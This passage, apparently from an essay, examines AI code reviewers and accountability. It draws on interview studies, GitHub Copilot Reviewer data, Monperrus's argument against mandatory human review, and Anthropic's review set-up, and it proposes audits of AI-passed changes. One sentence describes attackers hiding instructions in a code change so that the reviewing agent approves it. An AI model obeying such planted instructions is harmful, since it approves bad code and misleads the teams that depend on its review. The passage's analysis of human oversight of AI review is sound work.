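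*Engagement in Code Review* made a closer comparison between human and AI reviewers. Twenty engineers each submitted code they had written, and both ChatGPT and two or three other participants reviewed it. Alami and colleagues interviewed all 20 engineers in September 2024 and 15 of them again in August 2025. The researchers conclude that when a language model reviews their code, engineers answer to their own professional standards instead of to their team. One engineer said that if he relied on ChatGPT, he would have "no one to blame but myself".

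In the model, this means that M falls while L remains. We would therefore expect conscientious engineers to stay careful and others to become less careful, much as only the less committed food bank volunteers spent less time writing when an AI evaluated them. But this study also relied on interviews, and its participants did not know each other's names, so a harsh review could not hurt anyone's standing at work. Their remarks about teams therefore came from memories of real jobs.

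The interviews also show that it can be easy to avoid a strict human reviewer. One engineer said his team had two "extremely picky" reviewers, and that colleagues chose others when they could. Another tried not to add a harsh colleague to their reviews. An AI that reviews every change would remove this choice, unless engineers could adjust the AI to their liking. For the second interviews, the researchers did adjust ChatGPT's tone and format to each engineer's preferences, and the engineers said they were more willing to act on these reviews. A team could let engineers choose the AI's tone without letting them change what it checks.

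Engineers usually dealt with ChatGPT's comments alone, and Alami and colleagues warn that this could weaken team norms. When colleagues disagree about a comment, they may discuss it until the team adopts a guideline. An engineer who accepts or rejects an AI's suggestion in private may write good code without anyone else learning what they decided.

### Whether sole responsibility makes authors more careful

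One focus group participant said that with a language model as reviewer, "I'll be the only person responsible." This may not reduce accountability, because a colleague who approves a change shares the blame if it fails, which could tempt the author to be less careful.

An invented example shows how the two effects can compete. Suppose a colleague catches 40% of an author's faults, and each one caught costs the author 5 in embarrassment. Half of the faults the colleague misses cause trouble later. The blame is then worth 20, which the author and the colleague share equally. The author's expected cost from each fault is

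0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 5.

An AI that catches the same share causes no embarrassment, but leaves the author with all the blame:

0.6 × 0.5 × 20 = 6.

The author now has slightly more reason to be careful. But if the AI catches 70% of faults, the cost falls to

0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3.

A better AI reviewer gives the programmer less reason to be careful, because the programmer usually only has to fix the faults it finds before anyone uses the program. In the first section's example, better detection increased care because a sanction followed.

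Software can improve even if its authors become less careful. Suppose authors write 10 faults per 100 changes when a colleague reviews their code, and the colleague misses 6. If they write 15 when a better AI reviewer replaces the colleague, and the AI misses 30% of them, 4.5 get through. Authors would have to write 20 faults, twice as many as before, to cancel out the AI's advantage. A study of whether authors take less care therefore has to count the faults in the first version they submit, because the final version also reflects how good the reviewer is.

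### Contributions on GitHub after Copilot began reviewing

GitHub, the largest site for sharing open-source software, introduced an AI reviewer called Copilot Reviewer in February 2025. It comments on pull requests, but a human who maintains the project still decides whether to merge them. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 maintainers who began using Copilot Reviewer with 1,902 who did not. They followed both groups from March 2024 to February 2026 and estimated the reviewer's effect from the difference in how much the two groups' projects changed.

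| Outcome for maintainers who adopted the AI reviewer | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed | +10% |
| Pull requests from human accounts | +8% |
| Pull requests from bot accounts | +5% |
| Lines added per human pull request | −14% |
| Files changed per human pull request | −34% |
| Lines added per bot pull request | +4% |

Contributions from human accounts jumped in the first month, soon returned to their earlier level and eventually fell below those of the comparison group, a reversal that the average doesn't show. Bot contributions rose steadily.

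The researchers added one to every monthly count of pull requests before taking logarithms, so the percentages don't directly give the change in the number of pull requests. At typical levels in their data, the estimates correspond to a rise from about 1.3 to 1.5 pull requests a month from humans, and from about 0.09 to 0.15 from bots. The rise for bots is proportionally large but starts from a very low level.

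Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts belonged to AI agents. The rest follow fixed rules, such as proposing an update whenever a component has a new version. Xu and colleagues suggest that contributors handed work over to bots, but a bot that updates components can't write the new feature that a volunteer no longer submits. Maintainers who adopted one kind of automation may have adopted another as well.

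The early jump may partly reflect timing. A maintainer counts as an adopter from the first time Copilot reviews one of their pull requests, which is more likely in a busy month. The researchers excluded that first pull request but kept others from the same month. They also repeated the analysis to allow for maintainers who used Copilot only some of the time. In the repeated analysis, the estimate for human contributions is marked as highly significant, but it is smaller than its standard error (0.216 against 0.234), so it could easily be due to chance.

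The study gives little evidence of how much care people took. Smaller changes could be a good sign, since programmers have long advised each other to split up large ones, but they could also mean that people had become cautious or no longer attempted ambitious work. Human pull requests that Copilot had reviewed were merged slightly faster, at a rate about 4% higher than those it had not reviewed, while the rate for bot pull requests was about 21% lower. The researchers treat merging as a rough sign of quality, but a maintainer who trusts Copilot may merge sooner because they read less closely. The researchers did not count how many of the changes later caused bugs.

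This comparison also tests adding an AI reviewer rather than replacing human ones, because maintainers kept their authority over every merge. The later fall in human contributions could still be related to accountability. Many volunteers contribute partly for their reputation, and Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that maintainers and contributors communicated less after projects adopted rule-based review bots. If volunteers value a maintainer's attention, some may leave before the quality of anyone's work declines. The GitHub data can't show whether this happened.

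### The case for ending mandatory human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should stop requiring people to review routine changes. One reason is that human review has never been very good at finding serious faults. Researchers at Microsoft concluded in 2015 that it rarely caught deep errors in logic, and most comments concern style, small improvements or the purpose of a change. Developers at large companies still spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for a reply.

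An AI agent can read the whole program and its history, run the tests and fix the problems it finds. On SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, early language models solved fewer than 2%, while the best agents now solve more than 80%. SWE-bench tests whether a system can fix known problems, which is not quite the same as noticing unknown ones, but a system that can fix problems has much of what it needs to notice them.

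AI-written code makes the case stronger. A model can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing an error that is very hard to spot by reading them. The reviewer approves the code because it looks right and the tests pass. Monperrus calls the resulting assurance illusory. It may do harm, because the code's author and the company rely on a check that never really took place, and the reviewer can be blamed for an error they had no realistic chance of finding.

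Reviewers also have too much code to read. The AI company Anthropic says in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its engineers' code output tripled in a year. If a company's output tripled and each line took as long to review as before, review would rise from 10% to 15% of working hours to 30% to 45%. Most companies would let reviewers read faster instead.

Monperrus would have an independent agent review code that another agent wrote. People would step in when an agent was unsure, a change was especially risky, or the law required a named person to take responsibility. Several agents based on different models could review the same change, to reduce the chance that they all miss the same fault.

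### Who answers for a merged change

Monperrus considers the objection that automated approval leaves nobody accountable when a change causes harm, and replies that ethical questions about software belong in deciding what it should do and in monitoring it after release, rather than in code review. That reply is reasonable for a question such as whether an app should collect users' locations. It is less convincing when a faulty change stops a bank from making payments and the bank wants to know who approved it.

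Monperrus also says that agents can serve every stated goal of code review: finding defects, enforcing standards, sharing knowledge and keeping the team informed. Accountability isn't on this list, although the engineers in *Accountability in Code Review* described review as an important way of enforcing it. Agents could therefore meet all four goals without enforcing accountability.

A company could solve part of the problem by making authors fully responsible for whatever they merge. But accountability includes explaining one's conduct, and an author who had an agent write the code might be punished for it without knowing why it works as it does. Heander and colleagues point out that the model can't reliably supply the explanation, because any account it gives of its reasoning may be made up.

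Many programmers expect to keep reviewing code. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, including SAP and Ericsson. Over the next five years, 47% expected to spend more time on code review, 30% about the same and 23% less. Some mentioned legal responsibility as a reason for people to stay involved. One expected that developers would have to review both the code and the AI's review of it. These are predictions, and developers may have an interest in believing they will remain necessary.

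A larger survey suggests that AI review has not yet relieved the pressure. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Those who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests. That could be because the most overloaded developers tried it first. Among those asked how their reviewing had changed, 71% said they now focused more on higher-level matters such as design, and 14% disagreed.

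In the same survey, 31% said authors took comments on their code less personally than before, while 12% disagreed. Some interviewees thought this was because authors felt less ownership of code that an AI had written. If so, M can fall even when the reviewer is human, because the author no longer takes criticism of the code personally. This would make it easier for reviewers to say what is wrong with a change, but it would also give the author less reason to check the change before submitting it.

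People can check the AI's reviews without repeating all of them. The proposal to have people look only at changes the agents are unsure about misses the cases where the agents are confident and wrong. Monperrus acknowledges that an attacker could also hide instructions in a change to get the reviewing agent to approve it, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

As with police footage, a team could have people check a random sample of what the AI has passed. Suppose 1,000 changes pass each week, 20 of them with a serious fault, and developers have time to read 20 closely. Their sample would include a faulty change about one week in three. This would catch very few of the faults, but after some months the team would have a fair idea of how many the AI was missing. A named person could then be asked to explain why the team continued to trust the AI after seeing the results.

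### AI review and human sign-off at AI laboratories

AI laboratories have to settle these questions early because their own models write most of their code. Newman and colleagues list OpenAI among the companies that have built systems in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. They also quote another software company, StrongDM, whose rules for its agents forbid people to review the code. By contrast, Debian, a volunteer project that maintains an operating system, requires human review of every pull request.

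Anthropic describes an arrangement between these extremes, in which several AI agents review nearly every pull request its engineers submit but can't approve any. Anthropic says approval is "still a human call". The company says it built the system because reviewing had become a bottleneck. It adds that its customers' developers were overstretched and that many of their pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely.

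Before the company adopted the system, 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments, and afterwards 54% did. InfoQ (2026) gives further figures from the company:

| Size of change | Share in which the AI found something | Average number of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 |

Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is a good result if they checked every finding, but an engineer who ignores a doubtful comment may not bother to mark it.

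The AI found more faults per line in small changes than in large ones. It averaged half a finding in changes of fewer than 50 lines, which is more than 10 per 1,000 lines, and 7.5 findings in changes of over 1,000 lines, which is fewer than 7.5 per 1,000. Large changes may contain a lot of simple, repetitive code, or the AI may review them less thoroughly. A human approver would want to know which, because people are most tempted to skim large changes.

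The rise from 16% to 54% also came when AI review was added to existing human review. It shows that engineers now get more feedback, but not how careful they are. Comments would increase if the AI caught faults that colleagues used to miss, but also if engineers had started to submit worse code. The comments may not concern serious problems. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI assistance reported more minor issues but no more serious ones.

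Requiring a human to approve each change is a weaker safeguard if the same person requested the change. Heander and colleagues note that the reviewer of AI-written code is often also a co-author. An engineer who tells an agent what to build and then approves the result is checking their own work. A colleague who had no part in the change would be more independent, and their review would restore some of the social pressure that the interviewed engineers described.

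Anthropic's training material for customers describes a set-up in which every change needs approval from a code owner, a person responsible for that part of the program, whatever the AI finds. The AI's findings neither approve nor block the change, though customers can choose to block changes with serious findings. Claude, the company's model, can also fix faults that reviewers point out and manage its own pull requests until they are merged. In a team that used all these features, Claude could write, review and correct a change, and the code owner's approval might be the only step taken by a human. The value of that approval would depend on whether the owner had read the code or only the AI's findings. Auditors in the inspection game looked less closely when the AI's classification was reassuring, and a busy code owner has a similar reason to do so.

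A laboratory is well placed to measure these effects because it keeps every version of every change. To learn whether AI review makes authors less careful, it could tell some engineers that a colleague would be the first to read their next change, tell others that an AI would, and compare the faults in their first submissions. For part of the AI group, the same colleague would also see the AI's findings. This would show whether expecting a person to see the findings is enough to keep authors careful. A similar expectation did not seem to be enough to keep people honest when they reported coin tosses in Zurich.

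Approvers need a separate test. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of how AI-written changes affect reviewers, including whether they rely too much on automation, get tired, or lose their skills. A laboratory could plant harmless faults in a few changes, have the AI report nothing wrong, and count how many faults the approvers caught before the changes went live. It could then ask approvers who missed a fault what they had checked. If they could describe what they had read and why it seemed sound, they would at least be giving an account of their decision, even though it was wrong, which they would not be doing if they could only say that the AI had found nothing.
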